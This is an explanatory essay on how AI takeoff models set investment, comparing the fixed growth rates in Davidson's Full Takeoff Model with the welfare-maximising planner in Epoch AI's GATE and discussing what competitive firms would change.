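# Planner and competitive investment rules in models of AI takeoff

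## What takeoff models calculate and where investment enters

A takeoff model simulates the years in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of human intellectual work to being able to do all of it. Forecasters use these models to estimate how long this transition lasts and when it ends. The models track the world's stock of chips, the quality of training algorithms and the size of the largest training run (the computation that produces an AI model from data). All of these depend on money, so every takeoff model needs an investment rule, which sets spending on AI in each period.

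### Takeoff length and arrival date

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures takeoff as the time between two milestones. AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the first and 100% at the second, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the engineering and reorganization involved, and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. Each milestone also requires enough computing capacity to run AI in place of every person doing those tasks.

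Takeoff length is the number of years between the two milestones, so a shorter length means a faster takeoff. The arrival date is the calendar year in which AI reaches a given level of automation.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because one success such as automated driving could account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote, and roughly half of it went to human labor, so 20% of labor's share was about $10 trillion a year.

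Both milestones concern what AI could do. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes this "capabilities takeoff" from the "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's effect on the world. He guessed that capabilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, while deployment, if the AI is aligned, would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Regulation, caution and the usual delays in adopting technology account for the difference.

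Takeoff length and the date of full automation are separate outputs, and the same change can make the date earlier and the takeoff longer. In Davidson's 2023 simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times, the median date for full automation was 2043 and the median takeoff length was 2.9 years. Suppose that full automation needs a fixed amount of computation, but AI for the first 20% of tasks is easier to train than he assumed. The 20% milestone comes sooner, and because AI helps with research from then on, full automation comes sooner too, but the time between the two milestones is longer. Saying that a change "speeds up AI" is therefore ambiguous without specifying which output is meant.

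### Effective compute and the distance to cross

Computers train AI by performing floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Better algorithms need fewer of these operations to achieve the same result. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If algorithms from 2025 need a tenth of the computation that algorithms from 2020 needed for the same result, then one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP in 2020.

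In *GATE*, its model of AI automation, the research institute Epoch AI (2025) cites studies in which the raw computation needed for a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. Epoch also concedes that a single index loses information. An algorithm that reduces the computation needed for an existing ability and one that makes a new ability possible both appear as "more effective compute", though their economic effects may differ a good deal.

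The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Modelers express it in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Davidson's best guess was 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times, with anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

The evidence behind that guess is thin, as the width of the range suggests. The training run for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which comes to about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggest a gap nearer 2 OOMs, but they ignore that AI may be very good at some tasks long before it is passable at others, which would widen the gap. The gap could also be narrower because a job's tasks depend on one another, which makes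 it awkward to automate only some of them. AI that can take over a fifth of the work without a long reorganization may therefore be close to AI that can take over the whole job.

### What spending does to the speed

Three quantities multiply together to give the size of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, if growth compounds continuously. Hence the identity on which the rest of the calculation depends:

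growth of effective compute in the largest training run = growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

Takeoff length is then roughly the gap divided by the average speed. The example below uses invented round numbers. Software efficiency doubles every two years, which adds 0.15 OOMs a year, and FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, which adds 0.10. The gap is 4 OOMs. Only spending growth differs between the rows.

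| Dollars spent on the largest run | OOMs per year from spending | Total OOMs per year | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Double every two years | 0.15 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Double every year | 0.30 | 0.55 | 7 |

The timing of investment matters as much as the amount for takeoff length. If spending in the last row's scenario jumps once to twice its trend and stays there, the jump is worth 0.30 OOMs, or about six and a half months of progress at that speed. If the jump happens before AI reaches the 20% milestone, both milestones come six and a half months sooner and takeoff length does not change. If it happens between the milestones, only full automation comes sooner, and takeoff is six and a half months shorter. Investors might also spend early and then reach a spending limit, so that the final budget is no larger than it would have been anyway. In that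 case, takeoff gets longer because the 20% milestone comes sooner while the date of full automation does not change.

Such ceilings are realistic. A company can quickly enlarge its training run by using a larger share of the world's chips, but once it uses all of them, the run can grow only as fast as chip production and quality allow. Davidson gives this as one reason to expect a faster takeoff if full automation needs relatively little compute, because the largest run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began and would have room to grow.

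The table understates the role of money because it holds the first two terms fixed, when research budgets drive those terms too. AI also drives them once it can do part of the research, and the two effects multiply. If larger budgets double the research input and AI doubles it again, the input quadruples. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

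The usual way to link research budgets to efficiency is a semi-endogenous growth model. A simple version sets the growth rate of software efficiency S equal to θ × R^λ ÷ S^φ, where R is research spending, θ is the overall productivity of research, λ measures how much extra spending in the same year speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. With λ and φ both equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given budget buys, so the budget must double to keep growth steady. A constant budget produces ever slower growth. A one-time doubling of the budget above its trend temporarily speeds up progress and eventually leaves efficiency at twice its old path, with growth back at its former rate. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because spending decisions inside it determine the level of efficiency, but steady growth requires research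 effort that keeps growing. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) states the general result that long-run growth equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns.

### Three kinds of investment rule

Under a fixed-growth rule, the modeler sets the growth rates of spending in advance. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model works this way, with slower growth before investors recognize AI's potential and faster growth afterwards. Spending could be expected to speed up because the potential gains are much larger than research budgets. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* compares the $10 trillion a year that AI could add at the 20% milestone with research budgets at that time of about $100 billion a year for hardware and $20 billion for AI software. But no investor in the model makes this comparison. Davidson lists this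 among the model's limitations and calls his investment assumptions "hacky".

A planner rule replaces the preset rates with the choices of one imaginary decision-maker, who sets all spending to maximize the welfare of a representative household, a single consumer who stands in for everybody. *GATE* uses this rule, which Epoch says it chose to avoid arbitrary choices about the structure of AI markets.

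Under an equilibrium rule, each of several firms chooses its most profitable spending given what the others spend, and the solution is a set of budgets that no firm would want to change alone. In the simplest case, perfect competition, no firm is large enough to affect prices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses a competitive investment equilibrium to compare the private and social returns to AI capacity, and its appendix gives sufficient conditions for such an equilibrium to exist. Even under those conditions, the level of investment need not be unique. The same inputs could support more than one spending path, so a model may not give a single takeoff length.

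### When a planner and a market agree

It would be reasonable to ask whether the difference between a planner and a market matters. Economics has a well-known result, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, under which it often does not. The theorem concerns an economy with the following features:

- Markets are complete: people can trade every good, including goods delivered at a future date or only if some event happens.
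- There are no externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on others without payment.
- Nobody has market power, so every buyer and seller takes prices as given.
- Everyone has full information.

A competitive equilibrium in such an economy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. An economy with many households has many Pareto optimal outcomes, and a planner might prefer a different one from the market's. If there is a single representative household, the only Pareto optimal outcome is the one that household likes best, so the competitive equilibrium is also what the planner chooses.

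Firms keep building data centers until the last dollar invested earns just the market rate of interest. The household keeps lending until that rate just compensates it for consuming later. A planner would weigh the same return against the same delay in consumption, and so would invest the same amount. *GATE* can therefore present the planner's path as a possible forecast, on the assumption that the key markets are competitive.

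AI research fits the theorem badly, mainly because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhea. Once discovered, the formula could save any number of children without becoming scarcer. A better training algorithm is also nonrival, and so are the weights of a trained model, the numbers that store what it has learned.

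A firm that finds a better algorithm pays the whole cost of the search, but its rivals can learn from its publications, its products and the staff they hire away. Economists call this benefit to others a spillover. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $150 million to society, but the firm can collect only $60 million of that. A planner would fund the project, but the firm would not because it would lose money. Epoch acknowledges that the standard version of GATE may substantially overstate progress for this reason, and offers an optional correction that lowers the planner's perceived return to research.

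Nonrivalry also undermines the assumption that nobody has market power. A company can double a factory's output by building a second one with the same number of machines and workers, without inventing the product again. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and improving the idea as well more than doubles it. These increasing returns to scale are a problem for perfect competition, because competition pushes the price of an AI service down towards the cost of running the model for one more customer, which leaves nothing to pay for the training run or the research behind it. A firm that expects to recover those costs needs the market power to charge more, which can come from secrecy, patents or a head start.

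Markets are also incomplete. With complete markets, investors and workers could trade today on every possible course of AI progress, for instance through a contract that pays out only if full automation arrives before 2040. Existing markets fall far short of this, so firms and households bear risks they cannot pass on.

Spillovers alone would make a market invest less than a planner, but rivalry also gives firms a reason to invest more. Suppose another project costs $100 million, creates only $40 million of new value and takes $80 million of sales from a competitor. The firm gains $120 million, so it goes ahead. A planner would reject the project because the competitor's loss cancels out the $80 million, which economists call "business stealing". Theory alone doesn't determine whether business stealing outweighs the spillovers, and the balance could change during takeoff as AI becomes more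 valuable and the firms' positions shift. For a takeoff model, the question is whether letting competing firms set the budgets changes the year advanced AI arrives, the number of years it takes to go from 20% to 100%, or both.

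## Finding the rule in a model with fixed growth rates: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

In each period, the Full Takeoff Model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts that into the share of tasks AI can perform. It then calculates the output of three sectors: goods and services, chip research, and AI software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each sector combines capital, human labor and effective compute, and the sectors' output determines the levels of capital, computing power and automation at the start of the next period.

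Spending enters this loop in only a few places, and in each it grows at a rate that Davidson chose. Anyone who wants to add competing firms to the model has to find those rates and separate them from the parts that can stay as they are, such as the effective FLOP gap and the returns to research.

### Wake-up and the rates that follow it

Davidson calls the switch to faster spending growth "wake-up". He places it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, work worth about $3 trillion a year.

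Before wake-up, the people and equipment in chip research grow by about 4% a year and the workforce in software research by about 20%. The largest training run also follows a preset path. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of his study, Davidson expected the largest run to cost about $4 billion by 2030. From then until wake-up, it grows only as fast as the world's total computing power in the model.

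After wake-up, four growth rates do most of the work. The ranges below are the values he considered plausible.

| What grows | Central rate per year | Plausible range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computation worldwide | 22% | 10% to 40% | Chip revenue, wartime munitions, time to build a chip factory |
| Share of world computation in the largest run | 72% to 110% | 55% to 450% | Growth of training runs from 2012 to 2018 |
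| Research on chips | 17% | 8% to 35% | US defense and space research, chip companies' research budgets |
| Research on AI software | 25% | 15% to 40% | Numbers of authors of machine learning papers |

These growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 22% multiplies spending by e^0.22, or about 1.25, each year and doubles it in roughly three years.

Even with these fixed rates, investment depends partly on world GDP. The model sets spending on the largest training run as a share of world GDP, so if AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, that spending also grows four percentage points faster. Investment does not depend on how much profit another dollar would earn.

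The model also doesn't represent the decision to wake up, though Davidson had in mind governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies as the ones who would make it. Investment might grow because AI companies reinvest their revenue or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money, but he modeled neither route in detail and estimated the overall growth of investment directly.

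### The evidence for the rates

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes its investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For the figures on worldwide computation, Davidson looked at how fast chipmakers and other manufacturers had expanded. Semiconductor revenue grew by 6% a year from 2012 to 2020, and by 18% a year over the last two of those years. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021, and by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021.

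In the countries that fought the Second World War, munitions output mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. Davidson expected chip output to be harder to increase, because the supply chain is more complicated and existing factories cannot switch to making advanced chips as many did to munitions. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow by 14% to 35% a year, which he thought was optimistic. He gave little weight to the industry-wide revenue figures, took a range from each of the other three comparisons, and averaged the midpoints to get 22%.

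All of this evidence concerns how fast producers can expand. Davidson thought that after wake-up, investors would pay for more chips than factories could deliver, so production would be the limit. He also treated "dollars" spent on computation as a count of chips, and ignored the price increases that a surge in demand would cause. The 22% is an estimate of production capacity that the model uses as a spending rule.

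If rival firms bid harder for the same chips, some of their extra spending goes to chipmakers as higher prices, and training runs grow by less than budgets do. Replacing the fixed 22% growth rate with an equilibrium rule, in which firms choose their budgets, would therefore remove the model's current limit on chip production, and the model would need another one.

The growth rate of the largest training run's share of world computation is less clear. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, or about 210% a year. Davidson subtracted 30 percentage points for cheaper computation and another 30 for growing worldwide spending, which left 150% for the share. He expected engineering problems, such as spreading one training run across many more chips, to slow this growth, and guessed that the share would grow tenfold every two years, or about 110% a year.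 But a few pages later, the same document gives 75%.

Davidson's summary has the same problem, since one sentence gives the growth as both "3X per year" and "72%". These do not match if 72% is a continuous rate, because tripling in a year requires a rate of about 110%, while 72% multiplies the share by e^0.72, or about 2.1.

Whichever rate is right, the share cannot grow for long. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that one training run could realistically use at most about 10% of the computation the world could do in a year, for instance by using 30% of the world's chips for four months. In 2022, the share could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude before reaching that limit. Davidson expected only 1 to 2 orders of magnitude to remain by 2030, because training runs would grow faster than the supply of chips.

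Worldwide spending on computation has a ceiling too, at 10% of world GDP. The ceiling for the largest run is a tenth of that, or 1% of world GDP, though the model usually reaches full automation before spending gets that high. The ceiling on chip research is 1% of world GDP in the summary and 3% in the longer document.

Davidson settled on 17% annual growth for chip research after looking at cases in which a government or company had expanded research quickly. US defense research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. From 2016 to 2021, research spending grew by 17% a year at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and by 19% a year at Nvidia.

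The software evidence is weaker. Estimates based on the number of authors, adjusted for salaries, suggest research inputs grew by 20% a year in computer vision from 2012 to 2020, by 36% in language processing and by 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked data). Davidson suspected true growth was lower. He started from 20% and raised it to 25% to allow for the demand that would follow wake-up.

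Wake-up therefore speeds up software progress only slightly. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so raising research growth from 20% to 25% adds about 6 percentage points to efficiency growth, or less than 0.03 OOMs a year.

Annual spending on chip research speeds up more, but this takes years to have much effect because progress in the model depends on all the research done so far. Growth of that total passes 10% only after about eight years, by which time a takeoff of median length would be over.

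Davidson thought this might be too slow. Annual research spending could plausibly more than double suddenly before settling into slower growth, which would shorten the delay. He was unsure, though, whether the research sector could use that much money productively. A fixed growth rate rules out such a jump, even though firms that suddenly saw a large profit in better chips might well make one.

### From eight years to three

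Davidson reached his estimate of takeoff length in stages.

| Version of the calculation | Takeoff length |
|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | about 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | about 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | about 5 years |
| Median of the random simulations | about 3 years |

In the toy model, the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Giving the largest training run a growing share of the world's chips closes 1 OOM. Growing chip production, better chips and better software together close the other 3 at about 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes 7.5 years.

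The full model adds bottlenecks missing from the toy model and a more careful treatment of human investment, which together lengthen takeoff to 12 years. Its extra details include a delay between designing better chips and producing them, and the time needed to build up a stock of chips from each year's output. Letting AI contribute to research and the economy then cuts takeoff to 5 years.

Takeoff is even faster in the random simulations, for two reasons. They discard combinations of inputs that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and takeoff to about 4 years. They also allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median takeoff to about 3 years. Takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years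 in another tenth.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045, while Davidson's summary reports 2.9 years and 2043. Neither source explains the difference. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the website, says that Epoch was still developing the model, so the website's figures may come from a different version.

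The confusion over how fast the largest run's share grows has little effect on the toy model's result. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the share reaches its ceiling well before takeoff ends whether it grows at 72% or 110%, so it contributes the same 1 OOM. The rate matters more for small gaps. If the gap is 2 OOMs and the share can supply 1 of them, takeoff lasts about 2.5 years at 110% and 2.8 years at 72%.

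### How much the investment rates matter

Davidson tested the model by moving each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The amount of computation needed for full automation had the largest effect on takeoff length, followed in order by the effective FLOP gap, how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and the returns to software research. His seven most important inputs don't include a growth rate for investment.

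That ranking is limited evidence. Epoch AI, which coded the model and ran the simulations, calls the test behind it "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's study objects that holding all the other inputs at their defaults can mislead, because one input's effect may depend on the values of the others. The reviewer wanted to see each input's average effect across many values of the rest.

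Changing one parameter at a time is especially likely to miss the combined effect of investment rates, because they would probably move together. Heavy spending on AI software would probably come with heavy spending on chips, and Davidson built a strong correlation between the two into his random simulations.

The figures below are rough estimates of the size from the toy model, not outputs of the full model. They use the plausible ranges from the earlier table and assume a gap of 4 OOMs and no AI automation.

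| Rate varied | Takeoff at the low end | Takeoff at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computation worldwide (10% to 40%) | 8.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Research on AI software (15% to 40%) | 8.7 years | 6.2 years |
| Both together | 10.2 years | 5.4 years |

Varying both rates together roughly doubles the spread. The effective FLOP gap still matters more, since widening it from 2 OOMs to 8 in the same calculation lengthens takeoff from about 2.5 years to 17.5. On these numbers, a new investment rule could change takeoff length by several years and still not be the largest source of uncertainty.

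The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 and comparing its predictions with what happened over the next ten years. That would be a useful check on the rates before wake-up, but not on the faster rates afterwards, because AI was nowhere near automating 6% of cognitive tasks during that decade.

### What the fixed rates leave out

In an online reply to a reader, Davidson called the lack of profit incentives "a significant weakness" of his report. He suggested that even after wake-up, AI companies might struggle to capture the value they create, and so be unable to raise money for training runs much larger than about $5 billion. In that case, takeoff would be slower.

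In the toy model, if spending on the largest run stops growing, progress comes only from better chips and software, at about 0.3 OOMs a year. Crossing 4 OOMs then takes about 13 years instead of 7.5.

The funding limit could also delay the start of takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a $1 billion training run in 2030 would use the equivalent of 2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so a $5 billion run would use about 10^30 FLOP. Davidson's central estimate for AI that can perform 20% of tasks is 10^32 FLOP, a hundred times more. If spending stalled at $5 billion per run around 2030, both milestones would come later and the time between them would grow.

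Profit incentives could also make takeoff faster. Davidson describes a scenario in which one large buyer makes a deal for most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a system with 100 times more computation than any before it. If the gap is small, that one purchase could cover most of it. A firm might do this to get ahead of its competitors or to stop them from doing it first.

Competition can also make the largest training run smaller, because it divides the world's chips among more owners. Suppose ten firms each own a tenth of the world's computing power and spend four months on a training run. Each run uses about 3.3% of a year's computation, a third of Davidson's 10% maximum. The largest run is then about half an OOM smaller, which takes a little over a year to make up at 0.4 OOMs a year. The Full Takeoff Model cannot represent this effect, because it sets the largest run's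 share directly and does not include the number of firms.

The fixed growth rates probably already reflect some rivalry. Davidson points out that TSMC's revenue could grow quickly partly because it took business from other chipmakers. The munitions figures come from countries at war, and American defense and space research expanded during the Cold War. Raising the rates to represent an AI race would therefore count some of the rivalry twice. It is safer to replace the fixed rates with spending that firms choose, while keeping the physical limits on how fast the chip industry can expand.

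A preset rate also stays the same when the reasons to invest change. If a simulation draws poor returns to software research, software budgets grow as fast as they would with excellent returns. Davidson's random simulations compensate a little by correlating some inputs. When full automation needs less computation, investment tends to grow faster, because Davidson expected rapid growth to be easier from a low base. But once a simulation has drawn its growth rates, firms cannot cut their budgets if research yields little or raise them if a rival pulls ahead.

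A rule that responds to returns can produce very different spending than fixed growth rates do. In GATE, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

In the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, the modelers also set investment themselves by supplying the future paths of computing power and human research labor as inputs. AI speeds up software research as it improves, but higher expected profits do not lead anyone to buy more chips.

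## Finding the rule in a planner's model: Epoch's GATE

GATE's planner chooses the whole future path of AI spending at once on behalf of the representative household, instead of following preset growth rates. To put competing firms into the model, a modeler has to replace the planner's choice but can keep the equations that turn money into chips, better algorithms and automated tasks.

### What the planner maximizes

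The planner cares about consumption per person, c, in every future year t. Welfare is

welfare = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

The discount rate β is 5% a year by default and population growth g is 0.25%, so a given level of consumption per person counts for about 95% as much next year as this year. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as the household gets richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to about 37% of what it was.

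These numbers determine the return that the planner requires from an investment. A dollar spent on chips is a dollar not consumed today, and if the household will be much richer by the time the chips pay off, the payoff is worth less to it. Growth theory gives the required return r as

r = β + η × growth of consumption per person

The planner requires a return of about 8% if consumption grows by 2% a year, and 34% if it grows by 20%. Expecting an AI boom therefore gives the planner a reason to consume more now, which works against the reason to invest more.

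### Five uses for a dollar

Each year the planner divides world output Y among consumption, AI chips (I_Q), research on chips (I_H), research on software (I_S) and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines (I_K). The total cannot exceed output:

L × c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

L is the labor force, which in GATE is also the number of consumers. The planner also assigns human workers to tasks and splits computing power between training AI, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running AI, which puts more AI workers on the tasks it can already do.

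Research spending raises hardware efficiency H, the computation per year that a dollar's worth of chips performs, and software efficiency S. In its documentation of the model, Epoch AI uses the same equation for both. It is the semi-endogenous growth equation with a ceiling added. For software:

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I_S^λ × (log S_max − log S) ÷ (log S_max − log S_0)

S_0 is software efficiency in 2025, and S_max is its upper limit, by default 10,000 times S_0. The final fraction starts at 1 and shrinks to 0 as S approaches S_max. In GATE, software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year. With the default φ of 0.32, the initial budget would produce growth of only about 8% a year once efficiency has risen 100-fold, halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale.

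The default λ is 0.14, so extra money speeds up research very little. Doubling the research budget raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 10%, and multiplying the budget by 100 slightly less than doubles that rate. Money is the only research input in the equation, so AI can help with research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it. In Davidson's model, AI also does some of the research itself.

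Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to this part of the model in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thinks GATE does better than earlier models at showing how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. But he considers its treatment of software research a fatal flaw because, as far as he can tell, it ignores AI that works faster or better than people. He spent only about three hours on his review and skimmed some sections, but the equation supports his objection. Epoch AI agrees that GATE cannot produce a "software intelligence explosion" as people usually describe it. In the model, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

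Greenblatt also points out that GATE does not set aside computing power for research experiments, although he believes AI developers use more computing power for research than for training or useful work. In GATE, software research costs dollars but takes no chips away from anything else. A real company that wants to run more experiments has to buy more chips or train a smaller model.

### The cost of expanding quickly

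Purchases add to the chip stock, and about 30% of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs help only the chips built afterwards.

Buying many chips at once is expensive. If x is the computing power added during a year, as a multiple of the installed stock Q, then GATE sets total chip spending at

I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1)

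The parameter a, 2 years by default, reflects how long it takes to expand production. Epoch based it on data from 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent χ, 4 by default, has a weaker basis. Epoch used 2 for ordinary capital and judged that chips should be considerably harder to expand.

The formula gives the following costs for chips that would be worth $1 without any rush.

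| Computing power added in a year, relative to the installed stock | Average cost | Cost of the last chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (replaces worn-out chips) | $2.31 | $4.10 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $8 |
| 100% | $10 | $27 |
| 200% | $39 | $125 |

GATE's starting values imply that a chip budget of $200 billion, roughly what the major AI companies spent in 2024, adds 1.3 times the installed stock in a year. A budget of $20 trillion adds 5.1 times the installed stock, so a hundred times the money buys about four times as many chips. Allowing for worn-out chips, the stock ends the year at 5.8 times its original size with the larger budget and 2 times with the smaller one, a difference of slightly less than half an order of magnitude.

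In Davidson's model, doubling spending on the largest training run doubles its computation. In GATE, once spending is high, doubling the chip budget buys only about 20% more chips, and doubling the research budget speeds up research by about 10%. Two investment rules could therefore lead to very different budgets in GATE and still produce similar takeoffs.

GATE also treats the entire adjustment cost, the extra cost of investing quickly, as output that the economy uses up. In a real chip shortage, part of that cost would go to chipmakers through higher prices. A planner would ignore that part because it only moves money between members of the same household, but an AI company would have to pay it. Anyone adding firms to GATE needs to decide how much of the adjustment cost is output used up and how much is chipmakers' profit.

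### Where the planner stops spending

The planner shifts money between uses until no further shift would raise welfare. At that point, the last dollar in each use yields the same discounted gain. In symbols, the condition that follows from GATE's equations is

c^(−η) = V_S × ΔS = V_H × ΔH = V_Q × ΔQ = V_K × ΔK

The left side is the value of consuming one more dollar today. ΔS is the extra software efficiency that one more dollar of research buys, and V_S is what one more unit of software efficiency adds to welfare over all later years, discounted to today. The other terms are the corresponding quantities for hardware efficiency, computing power and ordinary capital.

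The formulas above give the size of each Δ. For software and chips they are

ΔS = λ × θ × S^(1−φ) × I_S^(λ−1) × the ceiling fraction

ΔQ = H ÷ (1 + a × x)^(χ−1)

Both shrink as spending rises, which eventually stops the planner from spending more. In dollar terms, the condition requires the last dollar in each use to produce extra later output with a present value of exactly $1, discounted at the required return r. Suppose the last dollar of software research is worth $1.20 and the last dollar of chips is worth $0.90. The planner moves money from chips to research, which lowers the return on research and raises the return on chips, until both reach $1.

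An equilibrium rule would change the V terms, because the planner counts the benefit of better software to everybody, while a firm counts only the revenue it expects to receive.

No formula gives the planner's solution directly, so a computer searches for it. GATE divides time into years and starts with a guess for how output and computing power are split in each one. The program calculates welfare and repeatedly adjusts all the choices to raise it. There are five free choices a year over 160 years, so the program has to set 800 numbers. GATE reports the results for the first 80 years.

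In the standard version, the planner also knows from the start how much computation full automation requires, so it spends heavily on chips years before AI produces much value.

### What the default run prescribes

When Epoch announced *GATE* in March 2025, the default run immediately put 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Epoch AI put the figure at 24%, which is the $25 trillion for 2025 mentioned earlier. Either figure is around 100 times the $200 billion that GATE uses for actual spending on computing power. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for the Stargate data center project would cover about a week of spending at these rates.

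These sums are so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do all of their work. Reaching that point even slightly sooner justifies a huge investment.

World output in the default run grows by 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI calls "far too aggressive to be plausible". The economist hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, were just as incredulous. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%.

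Epoch's announcement does not give a takeoff length, meaning the time it takes AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%. Epoch states that AI could do most tasks within two decades even on conservative assumptions, and that the growth gains arrive over roughly a decade. Users of the online version can estimate the takeoff length from its plot of the share of tasks AI can do each year. But the plot has one-year steps, so if takeoff lasts three years, a difference of a few months between two investment rules could easily not show up.

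The result would not be directly comparable with Davidson's either. GATE's default settings imply an effective FLOP gap of between 5 and 6 OOMs, depending on where the gap starts, while Davidson's best guess was 4. GATE's tasks also include physical work, which Davidson's exclude. To isolate the effect of the investment rule, a modeler would have to give both models the same gap and the same tasks.

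GATE's prediction for investment in 2025 was too high by about two orders of magnitude. Epoch has several possible explanations. AI companies may capture only a small part of the value they create. Investors may fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will become cheap enough to automate physical tasks, or follow each other in assuming that the future will look like the past. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Epoch could not identify the main cause, but it takes the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

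That evidence is weak, since a model that overstated the returns to AI would produce the same gap. If replacing the planner with competing firms lowered spending to realistic levels, competition might explain the gap, but regulation, doubts about robots or an error in the production function could explain it just as well.

In its guide to the online version of GATE, Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs are not Epoch's forecasts and that the exact numbers are unreliable. The search for the best path can also fail for some settings. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. Anyone comparing two investment rules in GATE should do this before attributing a small difference in takeoff length to the rules.

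### A planner that doubts full automation

One optional setting makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The user specifies several possible relationships between computation and automation and gives each a probability. The relationships are identical up to a point, after which all but one level off before reaching 100% automation. As AI improves, the planner discards the possibilities that progress has ruled out and revises its plan.

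Doubt reduces investment because the money may be wasted. The household's dislike of risk reduces investment further, since giving up consumption for nothing lowers its welfare more than an equal gain would raise it.

Epoch AI tested a planner that assigned a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that full automation was possible. Combined with an R&D wedge of 10, this uncertainty reduced first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion.

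Epoch did not report how this doubt affects takeoff length, but the setup suggests it could make takeoff shorter. The planner cannot rule out the pessimistic case until AI passes 30%, so it is still holding back when AI reaches 20%. Soon afterwards it learns that full automation is possible and has reason to spend more. The doubt would therefore delay both milestones, possibly the first by more than the second. This resembles Davidson's wake-up, except that the change in spending results from the planner's beliefs and is not preset by the modeler.

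A third option, besides doubt and the wedge, stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. This makes the tasks that still need people a tighter bottleneck. With all three options on, world output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

### The R&D wedge and its missing factor

The R&D wedge, ξ, is GATE's optional correction for research spillovers. It makes the planner undervalue research on both chips and software. The default is 8, and users can choose any value from 2 to 20.

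Epoch AI found that a wedge of 10 on its own barely changed AI investment in 2025. This may be partly because the wedge applies only to research, not to chip purchases, and the formula may also contribute.

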